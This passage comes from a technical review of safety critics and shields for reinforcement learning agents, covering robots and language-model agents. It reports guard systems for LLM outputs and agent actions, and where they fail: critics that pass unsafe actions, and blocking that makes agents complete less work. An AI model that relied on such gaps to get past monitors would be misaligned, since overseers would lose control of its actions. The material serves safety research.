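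| 250 | 14.9 / 12.9% | −10.7 / 9.7% | 78.7 / 5.4% | −2.3 / 0% |
| 1,000 | 14.9 / 8.3% | 5.3 / 4.5% | 57.1 / 3.6% | 8.3 / 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.7 / 7.0% | 6.1 / 4.0% | 57.9 / 3.6% | 12.9 / 8.2% |

Of the three intervals, updating every 250 episodes produced the most dangerous aircraft policy and severely reduced the ant's reward, but it gave the highest reward in the sinkhole task. In a fifth environment, the interval made no difference. The changing shield may not be the only cause of these differences. Before the first update, the shield has no data and classifies nearly every action as unsafe, so the fallback rule probably allows many of them. A longer interval therefore also gives the agent more time to explore before the shield restricts its actions.

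Chen and Nan freeze the task policy, so there is no task learning to disrupt. For the robot arm, they also decide when to hand over control using a copy of the critic that they refresh every 40,000 steps, so the rule doesn't shift with every training update.

### Adapting with frozen weights

A network can adapt to its surroundings without changing its weights if its input includes a history of earlier events. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses this approach, known as in-context learning. The agent trains on many versions of a task and learns to infer from earlier episodes which version it faces. At deployment, the policy and critic weights stay fixed while the history grows.

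The critic predicts the total cost still to come in the episode, and the shield compares this with the remaining cost budget $B$. Using the highest prediction $\hat Q^+$ from four critics, it gives each candidate action a weight of

$$\exp\!\big(-\max\{0,\ \hat Q^+(s,a) - B\}\big).$$

An action predicted to stay within the budget has a weight of 1, and an action predicted to exceed it by 2 has a weight of 0.135. If the agent has one candidate of each kind, both sampled from the policy, it takes the riskier one 12% of the time. The shield therefore discourages risky actions without blocking them, so experience can still correct false alarms, but the agent also sometimes takes actions that the critic correctly predicts will exceed the budget.

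The researchers compared the shielded agent with an unshielded one using the same kind of policy on five simulated benchmarks. In three navigation tasks, goals and obstacles were near the centre during training and near the edges during testing, and the agent could not sense them from a distance. For the point robot and the car, the shielded agent at first had higher costs than the unshielded one. Its costs were lower from the third episode onward for the point robot, by an average of 25%, and from the second onward for the car, by an average of 20%. The agent presumably had to run into some obstacles before it could infer their positions from its history.

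The benefits varied across the other tasks. With the shield, a simulated four-legged robot earned 31% more reward and had 74% lower costs. A two-legged running robot had 81% lower costs but earned 39% less reward.

Freezing the critic's weights prevents it from forgetting its training and lets developers test the exact network they will deploy. But the critic can then infer only the differences that its training prepared it for. If friction never varied during training, there is no reason to expect the critic to recognise a slippery floor from a few falls.

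The critic's estimates were also sometimes inconsistent from one step to the next. A cautious estimate should be at least as high as the immediate cost plus the discounted lowest estimate among the next candidate actions. On test trajectories, about 90% of steps met this condition in three tasks, but only 72% did in a small grid world and 71% with the running robot. Using the highest of the four estimates instead of their average raised the share from 79% to 90% for the car but slightly lowered it for the point robot. This more pessimistic choice therefore doesn't reliably fix the inconsistencies, and the critic can't learn from them while its weights are frozen.

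### Pausing to retrain

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) alternates between exploration and offline retraining. The agent has no separate critic or shield. It explores until a statistical test indicates that failures are too frequent, then practises avoiding them in a small simulation built from its own records.

The test estimates the failure rate from the episodes so far and stops exploration when the odds that the true rate exceeds a limit pass a preset level. It can't stop exploration before 50 episodes. For example, suppose the limit is 20% and all failure rates are equally likely at the start. After 15 failures in 50 episodes, there is a 96% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit, or odds of about 26 to 1. After 10 failures in 50 episodes, the chance is only 56%. The agent therefore has to fail repeatedly before it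 retrains.

Once exploration stops, the method groups the recorded states into boxes labelled safe or unsafe. It then searches this simplified model for counterexamples, small sets of states and actions that are enough to push the probability of failure over the limit. The agent trains on these counterexamples by replaying recorded transitions. Each time it reaches an unsafe state, it receives a penalty that lowers the value of the actions that led there.

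Replaying old failures also protects against forgetting, since one accident can be used for training many times. The method never blocks actions, so random exploration can still try those it has wrongly penalised. Ji and Filieri prove that, with high probability, the error of labelling safe states as unsafe can eventually be reduced below any chosen level.

They tested the method on four small navigation tasks, with ten runs each, against ordinary learning algorithms.

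| Task | Safety rate, ordinary → with retraining | Reward, ordinary → with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 30% → 57% | 0.92 → 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 34% → 44% | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | 55% → 69% | 0.75 → 0.78 |
| Mars terrain | 68% → 78% | 0.95 → 0.86 |

The 40.3% average drop in violations given in the paper's abstract is actually the average relative increase in the safety rate. The violation rate fell by about 29% on average. The reported safety rates were below the targets of 65% for the frozen lake and 80% for the other tasks. On the grid, however, the agent improved quickly and needed no more retraining after the first 1,000 episodes.

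### What happens to cost estimates at the switch?

A policy trained offline under a cost limit can keep learning online without a shield. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) presents Marvel, a framework for this. In its standard implementation, the policy and its critics first learn offline with CPQ, then go through another step on the same data. They then continue learning online with soft actor-critic and a Lagrangian penalty.

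The cost critic keeps its weights when it moves online, but its training objective changes. CPQ treats untried actions as unsafe, so a high score may mean only that the data don't include the action. The online method uses the same score as an estimate of expected cost, so the agent may avoid good actions until new data lower the estimates.

Inherited cost estimates can also be too low, which may be why CPQ far exceeded its limit in one of the DSRL car tasks. A policy that relies on them will probably exceed its limit online too, until further training corrects the critic.

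The starting size of the penalty also matters when learning switches from offline to online. Marvel takes this value as an input and adjusts it with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Adjusting the penalty quickly can compensate for some of the critic's errors, but the change applies to all actions and can't target the ones the critic has misjudged.

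This kind of fine-tuning can gradually undo excessive caution because the agent may still try penalised actions. If a shield uses the same scores to block those actions, the agent gets no data to correct the scores. Pessimism that would have been temporary in an unshielded agent can then become permanent. Developers could retrain the critic without the pessimistic term before deployment, but this could bring back the false-safe errors the pessimism was meant to prevent.

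### Choosing between a frozen and an updated critic

The four main systems differ in what they change and in whether the agent can retry an action that it has judged too risky.

| System | What changes at deployment | What happens to a risky action |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* | Model, shield and task policy | The shield blocks it, except during random exploration |
| *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* | Only the history given to the networks | It becomes less likely |
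| Chen and Nan | Critic and recovery policy | The guardrail corrects or replaces it |
| Ji and Filieri | Task policy, with pauses for retraining | Its value falls, but the agent can still choose it |

Their results don't show whether updating is better, because the main comparisons don't run the same critic both frozen and updated. Recovery RL includes this comparison for its block task, where freezing the critic and recovery policy did much less harm than skipping their pre-training. That was one simulated task, with deployment conditions presumably close to those in the offline data. Updates should matter more if the robot or its surroundings change.

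Whether the critic should keep learning also depends on how much harm a failure would do. A robot that sorts toy blocks can safely learn from its mistakes, but if a single failure is unacceptable, waiting for failures to correct the critic defeats its purpose. Near misses can help in that case. A critic that learns from distances, like Chen and Nan's, can raise its risk estimate after the robot passes within a centimetre of a glass without breaking it. This works only if the robot can measure how close it came to failing, and some failures happen without such a warning.

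Developers can also collect data during deployment and use it to retrain a separate copy of the critic. They can test the copy on recorded failures, including old ones, before it replaces the critic in use. This prevents an untested update from weakening the shield, but the old critic keeps making the same mistakes until the replacement is ready.

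## What can be guaranteed?

Proving that a neural network critic trained on recorded data will prevent every failure requires assumptions that are hard to check. Weaker guarantees are available, and they differ in what the user has to know beforehand and in whether the limit on risk holds at every step, over a whole episode, or only on average.

| What has to be true | What the method then promises | What breaks the promise |
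|---|---|---|
| The model of the environment is correct | At every step, a safe enough way to continue | A wrong model, or states where every action is risky |
| The true model lies within estimated error bounds | The same, with high probability over datasets | Unlisted outcomes or a changed environment |
| Calibration data resemble future data | A limited error rate, on average over cases | A policy that changes after calibration |
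| The learned safety function is correct everywhere | Safety at every step, or a limit on discounted risk | An error in any state the agent reaches |

### A known model

If the model is known, a program can calculate risk instead of learning it. The software of Pranger and Könighofer takes a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, a safety rule and a risk threshold. For each action it calculates

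$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, m(s'),$$

where $m(s')$ is the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from $s'$. A standard way to find $m$ is to give unsafe states a value of 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly replace each safe state's value with that of its least risky action until the values settle.

In the two-state example, always choosing "slow" avoids failure, so $m$ is 0 in both states. The only risky action is "fast" in state 2, with a risk of 0.3. This calculation has no discount, so a distant failure counts as much as an immediate one. Like a separate backup policy, it also avoids the circular dependence between critic and shield.

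With a threshold of 0.01, the agent can follow any allowed action with a course that fails at most 1% of the time. But nothing makes it take that course, and at the next step it may accept another 1%. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that with a threshold $\lambda$, the probability of failing within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

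An action's risk includes the chance that it fails immediately, so no allowed action can fail immediately with a probability above the threshold $\lambda$. Over 100 steps, this limits the probability of failure to 63% for a threshold of 0.01 and 9.5% for 0.001. An agent that takes a new risk of exactly $\lambda$ at every step reaches this bound. Calculating risk over a longer horizon doesn't lower the bound.

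Pranger and Könighofer used these two thresholds in their lava grid world. The agent still fell a few times during the five training runs at each setting, as expected with thresholds above zero. In a second grid world, where an opponent could catch the agent, they used a threshold of 0 and calculated risk as if the opponent always made the worst possible move. A threshold of 0 stops risks from adding up, but it is useless where every action carries some risk.

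The proof also assumes that the agent never reaches a state where every action exceeds the risk threshold. The agent can reach such a state even with a perfect model. Suppose an action has a 0.02 probability of leading to a state where even the best action fails half the time. The first action's risk is 0.01, so the shield allows it. If the agent reaches that state, Pranger and Könighofer's shield lets it take the least risky action, which has a 50% chance of failing.

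The tests could not show what happens when the model is wrong, because the software generated the model from the game itself. A real robot would need a hand-written model and a function that translates sensor readings into the model's states. The software currently handles only small state spaces.

### A model estimated from data

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) replaces the known transition probabilities with estimates from a dataset. The user still has to specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The method puts an interval around each transition's observed frequency. Together, the intervals define a set of plausible models, and the shield evaluates each action under the worst of them, as the adaptive shield described earlier does by default.

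Suppose an action reached the goal in 90% of recorded tries and fell into a hole in the other 10%. If the margin of error is 5 percentage points, the action has a 15% chance of falling under the worst plausible model, so a shield with a threshold of 20% allows it. If the margin is 15 points, that chance rises to 25% and the shield blocks the action. For longer routes, the calculation works backwards from the targets and unsafe states, using the best action and the worst plausible probabilities at each step.

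The margin for an action with $N$ recorded tries is

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance that one interval misses the true probability. Galesloot and colleagues allow a 10% chance that any interval is wrong and divide it equally among all the transitions.

Such a guarantee requires a lot of data. One test by Galesloot and colleagues is a frozen lake with 64 squares and four actions. If each action has three possible outcomes, there are 768 transitions, and the margin after 100 tries of an action is still 0.22. An action that leads straight to either a hole or safety, and has never led to the hole, must be tried about 120 times to pass a threshold of 0.2 and about 48,000 times to pass a threshold of 0.01. Galesloot and colleagues chose their formula for the margin because it is simple, and they note that tighter ones exist. With an exact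 calculation for actions with no recorded failures, about 900 tries would be enough to pass the 0.01 threshold.

These figures leave out a prior that pulls each estimate towards equal probabilities. The formula is proved for raw frequencies, so the 90% confidence is not exact when the prior is strong and there is little data.

The shield guarantees that, for at least 90% of datasets, every action it allows leaves the agent a way to reach a target safely with a probability of at least $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the risk threshold. This guarantee applies at each step and doesn't account for risks already taken, so risk can still add up over multiple steps. For up to 10% of datasets, the shield may allow actions that are too dangerous, and the user can't tell from the data that this has happened.

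Galesloot and colleagues use the shield while calculating a policy offline. It removes actions from the list that the planning algorithm may choose from, since no action is executed at this stage for it to intercept. The algorithm improves on the policy that collected the data but keeps that policy's behaviour wherever an action has too few records. Such methods usually have to assume that the old policy is safe, but here the shield also removes the old policy's dangerous actions and divides their probability among the allowed ones.

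Using the shield during online exploration is left to future work. One difficulty is that the 90% guarantee applies to a single shield computed from a single dataset. If an agent recomputed its shield after every batch of experience, the intervals would have to hold at every recomputation, which would require a stricter error allowance.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each setting 1,000 times on four benchmarks. In the largest, a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better on average than the typical run without it, for every dataset size. However, they judge safety mainly from the reward, so they can tell that a policy sometimes fails when its average reward is negative but can miss failures when the average is positive.

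A fixed threshold also permits more risk as data accumulate, because narrower intervals make the estimated worst case less severe and more actions pass. For this reason, the shielded version of the old policy performed worse with larger datasets in some benchmarks.

### Calibration data that resemble future data

Conformal prediction uses calibration cases with known answers to choose a threshold for a learned predictor, without needing a model of the environment. To calibrate a safety critic, for instance, a developer could collect 99 actions known to be dangerous and sort them by the critic's score. If the shield blocks every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of these, it will miss a new dangerous action at most 5% of the time.

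The guarantee holds even if the critic is inaccurate. If the new action comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the shield misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five. A less accurate critic needs a lower threshold, so it raises more false alarms. The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

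The 5% is an average over calibration sets and new cases, so a critic could still miss every dangerous action involving glass bottles if bottles are rare enough.

Scarbro and colleagues apply conformal prediction to an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, which they divide into 15 possible states. The calibrated network outputs a set of states that should contain the true one in, say, 95% of cases. The shield allows an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. For example, if the aircraft might be in the centre or at the left edge, the shield blocks a left turn.

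The system was built from 5,500 simulated images, 15% of them used for calibration, and outcomes were calculated for runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures but produced larger sets of estimates, so often no action was acceptable for every estimate in a set. The aircraft finished its run more often with 95% coverage than with a shield that relied on a single estimate, but with higher coverage it finished less often because it was very likely to get stuck.

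Coverage of 95% per image also allows frequent errors over a whole run. If the errors were independent, at least one set would leave out the true state in 79% of 30-step runs. Most of these errors need not cause an accident, but we can't tell from the guarantee how many do.

Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established even the single-step guarantee, because their calibration data come from an aircraft that acts at random without a shield, but the shielded aircraft visits different states. They propose collecting new calibration data with the shield on and repeating the process, but did not test this.

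### What happens when the policy changes?

A learning policy breaks exchangeability. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) states that every policy update violates it, because the new policy produces trajectories from a different distribution. How much this matters depends on the size of the change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a formula for the new limit on the miss rate:

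$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d - d^2).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the original limit, $N$ is the number of calibration cases, and $d$ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions. With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, a distance of 0.1 raises the limit to 24%. Developers rarely know this distance before they deploy the new policy.

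The safety filter itself can cause the change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibration turns a safe system into one that always fails. An object on a line must stay to the right of an edge. The model of its motion predicts that a push to the right moves the object right, but the push actually moves it left.

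During calibration, the controller pushes gently to the left, so the object drifts right and stays safe. In 90% of these runs, the model's error never exceeds 1.34. To allow for an error of that size, the filter then pushes hard to the right, which sends the object over the edge in every run. The harder push also makes the model's error larger than any seen in calibration. Few real models have the direction of motion backwards, as this one does, but any filter that changes the agent's actions can change the errors it was calibrated for.

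To fix this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the controller in episodes. They collect new calibration data under the current controller, then add an allowance for how much the next update could increase the error. The next controller then keeps a run safe with at least the chosen probability, and this guarantee holds with high probability over the calibration data. The allowance requires limits on how sharply the system and the controller respond to small changes. It also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it may be too large to be useful for long tasks.

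Another approach is to limit how far the new policy may depart from one known to be safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking any action to the safe policy's. Suppose the safe policy pushes the milk carton fast 10% of the time, and fast pushes break it 5% of the time while slow ones never do, so the overall failure rate is 0.5%. A new policy that pushes fast half the time would raise this to 2.5%. We can calculate that from the safe policy's data by giving each fast push five times its original weight. If the cap is 2, the new policy can push fast at most 20% of the time, so its failure rate is at most 1%.

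Prinster and colleagues choose the cap from calibration data so that the expected loss stays within the user's limit. They also correct for the bias introduced by picking the boldest policy that looks safe, which favours policies whose risk the data understate. The method needs a safe starting policy and an environment that doesn't change. It also can't try an action that the safe policy never takes, because no finite cap would permit it.

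This guarantee again concerns an average. If nine deployments out of ten carry no risk and the tenth fails 10% of the time, the average failure rate is 1%, which understates the risk to the tenth robot's owner. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim instead to make it unlikely that any selected policy exceeds the risk limit. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds as the amount of data grows without bound and not for any particular number of rounds. They also assume that the situations the agent faces are independent of its earlier actions. That may suit a system answering separate questions, but it doesn't hold for a robot pushing a carton, because each push changes where the carton is next.

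### Barrier functions and accurate critics

The remaining guarantees depend on the learned safety function itself. SQRL's theorem assumes an exact critic, and the bound for conservative safety critics needs an overestimate of risk that can be impossible to achieve. Control theory has a similar kind of function with a stronger promise, the control barrier function $B(x)$. It is positive or zero in a region that contains no unsafe states, and in every state of that region some available control $u$ has to satisfy

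$$\nabla B(x)\,\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) + \gamma B(x) \ge 0.$$

The bracketed expression is the direction and speed at which the state changes under control $u$, so the first term is the rate at which $B$ changes. The condition lets $B$ fall, but limits how fast it can fall more tightly as it approaches zero. If $B$ is a robot's distance from a wall and $\gamma$ is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from one metre away, but only 0.2 metres per second from ten centimetres. A filter enforces the condition by projection. If $B$ and the equations of motion are correct, a robot that starts in the region never leaves it.

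*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains such a function on recorded safe and unsafe trajectories. The training loss pushes $B$ above zero in safe states and below zero in unsafe ones, and penalises violations of the condition on recorded steps. A further term lowers $B$ in the states predicted to follow from random actions taken in safe states, so the filter avoids unfamiliar states as well as dangerous ones. In four simulated environments, this method kept agents safe more reliably than earlier methods, with little effect on task performance.

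This function is trained but not verified. A low training loss shows that the condition holds, or nearly holds, at the recorded points, but the robot will also pass through states between them, where $B$ may be wrong. The equations of motion are also learned, so even a function that met the condition everywhere might fail on the real robot. The same caution applies to *V-OCBF*, which learns its barrier without a model of the motion.

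Verification means proving that the condition holds in every state of the region. One way is to combine data with a limit on how fast the condition's value can change. If the condition holds with 0.1 to spare at a recorded state and its value can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it holds everywhere within 0.05 of that state. Covering a square with sides of length 1 takes a grid of 225 such states, and covering the six-dimensional equivalent takes about 240 million. Tabbara and Sibai note that such proofs assume the data cover the whole region where the system will operate, and offline datasets tend not to. Algebraic methods that construct a correct barrier directly also fail beyond a few dimensions.

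Some researchers instead check learned barriers with conformal prediction. This gives a probabilistic guarantee only for states drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it also may not hold when the policy changes.

### How much can testing show?

A developer who can't prove anything about a critic can still run the finished system and count failures. If the true failure rate per episode is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

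$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is a 95% upper bound. Supporting a claim that the system fails in at most 0.1% of episodes therefore takes about 3,000 episodes with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Many of the experiments described so far are much too small for such claims. For example, the uncertain safety critic of Bethell and colleagues completed its button task in all ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate of unfinished runs as high as 26%.

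The test episodes have to be independent and similar to those at deployment. Three thousand runs in one kitchen are weak evidence of how a critic will perform in a kitchen with a different fridge. Choosing among several critics also weakens the evidence. A critic that fails in 0.1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, so if a developer tests 20 such critics, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so by luck.

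The calculation also requires the policy and the critic to stay fixed, because once either changes, the earlier episodes tested a different system. A robot that updates its critic every night would need 3,000 new episodes after each update, which would take 50 hours at one minute per episode.

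## What has been tested outside simulated benchmarks?

Researchers have tested safety critics on a few robot arms and walking robots, mostly with ten or fifteen runs per condition. Others have used critics to steer language models' text or software agents' actions, but on test prompts and in simulated environments, not with real users.

### A robot arm and a bag of sweets

A robot that picks up an open bag of sweets can spill them, and the motion of a soft bag is hard to describe with equations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead trained a system to recognize the danger from camera images. Seo and colleagues later added uncertainty estimates to this design.

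The training data were 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of grasps without a spill and 150 of grasps with one. The team hand-labelled the images that showed failures. They trained a world model and a failure classifier on these data, froze both, then trained a reachability critic and a recovery policy as in UNISafe. In a simulated version with blocks, the classifier flagged a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the critic flagged one at step 14, when they began to tip.

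On the real arm, the shield checked 15 proposed actions a second. The team tested it with two frozen task policies, running each policy 15 times with the shield and 15 times without. The weaker policy had been trained on demonstrations in which the bag's opening was sealed, and had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 runs without the shield and in 4 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. If the shield had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The stronger policy dropped one sweet in one run with the shield and one sweet in one run without it. One spill in 15 runs is compatible with a true spill rate as high as 28%.

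Nakamura and colleagues counted only runs in which the robot grasped the bag, so their results don't show whether the shield made the robot miss the bag more often.

They also replayed a recorded unsafe lift under new conditions. The shield prevented spills with bags of two other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. They suggest that the network recognised the new bags as bags, but had learned to predict the movement of only one kind.

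The same paper also compared critics in simulation. The robot had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, from 50 starting positions. It failed in 36% of attempts without a shield and in 20% with the reachability critic, which left no attempt unfinished. With an SQRL-style critic trained on the same world model, it failed in 28% of attempts at a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced failures to 22% but left 70% of attempts unfinished. The researchers may have tuned the SQRL-style critic less carefully because it was a rival to their own method, but such sensitivity to the threshold would be a serious problem on a real robot.

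### Walking robots under attack

In *Gameplay Filters* (2024), Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues trained a shield for four-legged robots entirely in simulation. During training, an adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 50 newtons to make it fall, while a safety policy learned to bring it to a stable stance. At deployment, the shield checks each proposed action in a short physics simulation before the robot acts. The simulated robot takes the action, then follows the safety policy while the adversary attacks. If it reaches a stable stance without falling, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

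This shield relies on a simulation rather than a critic's score, but the team also tested a critic-based shield, making this one of the few comparisons of the two on hardware. People tugged the first robot, a Ghost Robotics S40, on flat ground. It also walked over uneven ground, which the training had not modelled.

| Ghost Robotics S40 | No shield | Critic | Simulated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging: runs with a fall | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
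| Tugging: tugs withstood | 6 of 16 | 22 of 28 | 53 of 56 |
| Uneven ground: runs with a fall | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Uneven ground: time steps overridden | – | 22% | 19% |
| Uneven ground: time to goal, relative to no shield | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

On uneven ground, the critic intervened slightly more often than the simulated games did, yet the robot fell as often as it did with no shield. The timing of interventions therefore seems to matter more than their frequency. With the critic, the robot also fell when tugged with a force of 40 newtons, well within the range used in training. With the simulated games, the weakest tug that made it fall was 52.7 newtons. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they could not reproduce identical conditions for each method, and the tugging test's difference of three falls in ten runs could easily be chance.

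The shield made the robot safer but slower, so that crossing uneven ground took two and a half times as long as in the unshielded runs that succeeded.

On a second robot, a Unitree Go2, the task policy fell in all ten tugging runs without the shield and in two with it. The manufacturer's walking controller, with no shield, fell in three. The shield made a fragile policy about as stable as a good controller, which is useful, but the drop from ten to two makes it look more impressive than it is.

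Better training can make a critic more robust. *MAGICS* (2024) uses a different algorithm to train the critic against an adversary. In a 25-second demonstration, a Go2 using its value-based filter withstood tugs that peaked above 120 newtons. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* gives the critic laser-scanner readings and an estimate of current disturbances so a single filter can adjust to new obstacles. The filter worked with several walking controllers on a Unitree Go1.

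The definition of safety can also cover too short a period. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested a Go2 robot jumping a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side safely left it liable to fall on landing. The paper's proposed filter also requires it to stay safe afterwards.

### Was the robot still learning?

Nakamura and Nguyen and their teams shielded policies that had stopped learning, so these tests can't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the critic's errors. In the closest case to an adapting policy, a person steered Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm by remote control. The shield stopped the operator from jerking the bag up by its closed end, slowed sideways movements and allowed a lift by the open end. Nakamura and colleagues describe these cases but give no failure counts.

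Recovery RL's surgical robot learned while its safety filter was active, in three runs per method. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first trains a critic and a fallback policy against a worst-case opponent, independently of the task, and then uses them to filter actions during reinforcement learning for games between robots. Training the filter first keeps it independent of the task policy, which changes during learning, but the filter must then handle any action that policy outputs.

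### Steering a language model's answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions between states are not random, because the chosen token is simply added to the text.

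Failure means exceeding a safety budget $d$. A separate model, trained to judge harmfulness, assigns a cost $C_t \ge 0$ to each step, and the state includes the remaining budget,

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

Dividing by the discount $\gamma$ keeps the remaining budget on the same scale as the next cost. Since costs are never negative, an answer that has exceeded its budget can't become safe again.

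The "almost surely" in the title comes from giving an infinite penalty to any answer that uses up its budget. Any policy with a nonzero probability of producing such an answer has an infinite expected cost, so an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and does not cover approximations to it.

The working system, InferenceGuard, approximates it. The language model stays frozen, and a small critic reads its internal activations. To train the critic, Ji and colleagues had the model write five answers to each training prompt in a safety dataset and recorded whether each answer stayed within the budget. The critic learns from complete answers rather than by bootstrapping, so a wrong estimate for one token can't spread to earlier ones. But it estimates what happens if the unguarded model writes the rest,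 so it may wrongly flag openings that a guarded model could finish safely.

When answering, the system generates several continuations, each a block of tokens. It heavily penalises those with a predicted chance of 50% or more of exceeding the budget, and extends the most promising ones. This threshold is far more lenient than the 0.1 common in robotics. The system can use it because it also penalises completed answers that exceed the budget.

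On test prompts from the same dataset, 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety, all answers stayed within the budget, and they scored higher for helpfulness than those of the other methods. Some of the 100% must be due to Beaver's earlier training. The 9% of failures with Alpaca show how far the system is from the policy in the theorem. The model that supplied the safety cost also scored the answers, so 100% means only that this model scored no answer as over budget, and a person might still object to some of them.

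### Screening the actions of agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies a reachability critic to language model agents. The guard, ReGuard, is a small language model (one billion parameters) trained beforehand by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It reads a description of the situation, scores the proposed action and supplies a replacement if the score is too low. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights, and the team used one guard to protect agents of different sizes.

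In the main test, the agent steers a simulated car past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight on. When ReGuard did all the steering, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, a 2025 model tested with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, failed in 59.4%, though newer models may do better. A policy with direct access to the car's position still failed in 13.2%, so much of ReGuard's failure rate reflects the difficulty of the task.

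The critic was less reliable than the recovery policy. It passed 44% of the actions from which ReGuard failed to recover, because it overestimated how well the recovery policy would work. Pandya and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. When the classifier simply stopped the agent, the agent reached its goal no more often than without a guard. Adding a good recovery policy didn't help much, because the classifier's warnings came too late.

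In another test, the guard advised a second language model that played a simulated driver. The guard gave advice at 62% of steps, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% while successes rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to urgent advice, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The team had given the guard the correct steering action, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to judge risk. In a shopping task with a $50 budget, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within the limit. GPT-4o did equally well without safety training for the task.

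A guard can also use a language model to predict an action's consequences, without training a critic. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents. When predictions could block actions in digital office-type tasks, all four agents scored 3 to 10 points higher out of 100 on following the rules, but three completed less of their work. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for three. Blocking used about six times as many tokens in the digital tasks and three times as many in the household tasks.

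Some of the safety gains persisted when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions. Having to reconsider may help an agent even when the warning is wrong. Tests of trained critics could check for this by including a shield with scrambled scores.

### What carries over from robots to language models?

The arguments for looking several steps ahead and for having a recovery policy both carry over well. A recovery policy is needed because an agent that refuses to steer a moving car can cause a crash. The first difference is what counts as a failure.

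Harm in an agent's text or tool use is harder to label than a fall or a shopping cart over budget. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) provides 155,780 examples for training guards, with safety labels decided by models. Its checks of the source data found contradictory trajectories, in which a step was labelled safe after an earlier unsafe one. A critic trained on such labels could learn to rate the steps after a password leak as safe. The text may also lack the information needed to judge an action, in which case more examples of the same text wouldn't help. According to *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), whether an action is safe depends on the user's intent and on what the agent has authority to do, neither of which is in the model's input.

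*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can also cause harm by failing to act. A shield that only checks tool calls can't prevent this, because there is no call to reject. A critic could in principle score waiting like any other action, but only if its training data labeled missed duties as failures.

Starting over after a mistake is easier for a language model that is only writing text than for a robot. InferenceGuard can discard a bad paragraph before anyone reads it, whereas the milk robot can't take back a push. Language-model agents fall in between, since they can delete a draft email but not recall a sent one. Developers can also let agents fail in isolated environments, and *HazardAuditor* (2026) trains its guard on what agents did with real tools in controlled environments. But Pandya and colleagues list as a limitation the need for a simulator that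 reports outcomes reliably, because many tasks don't have one.

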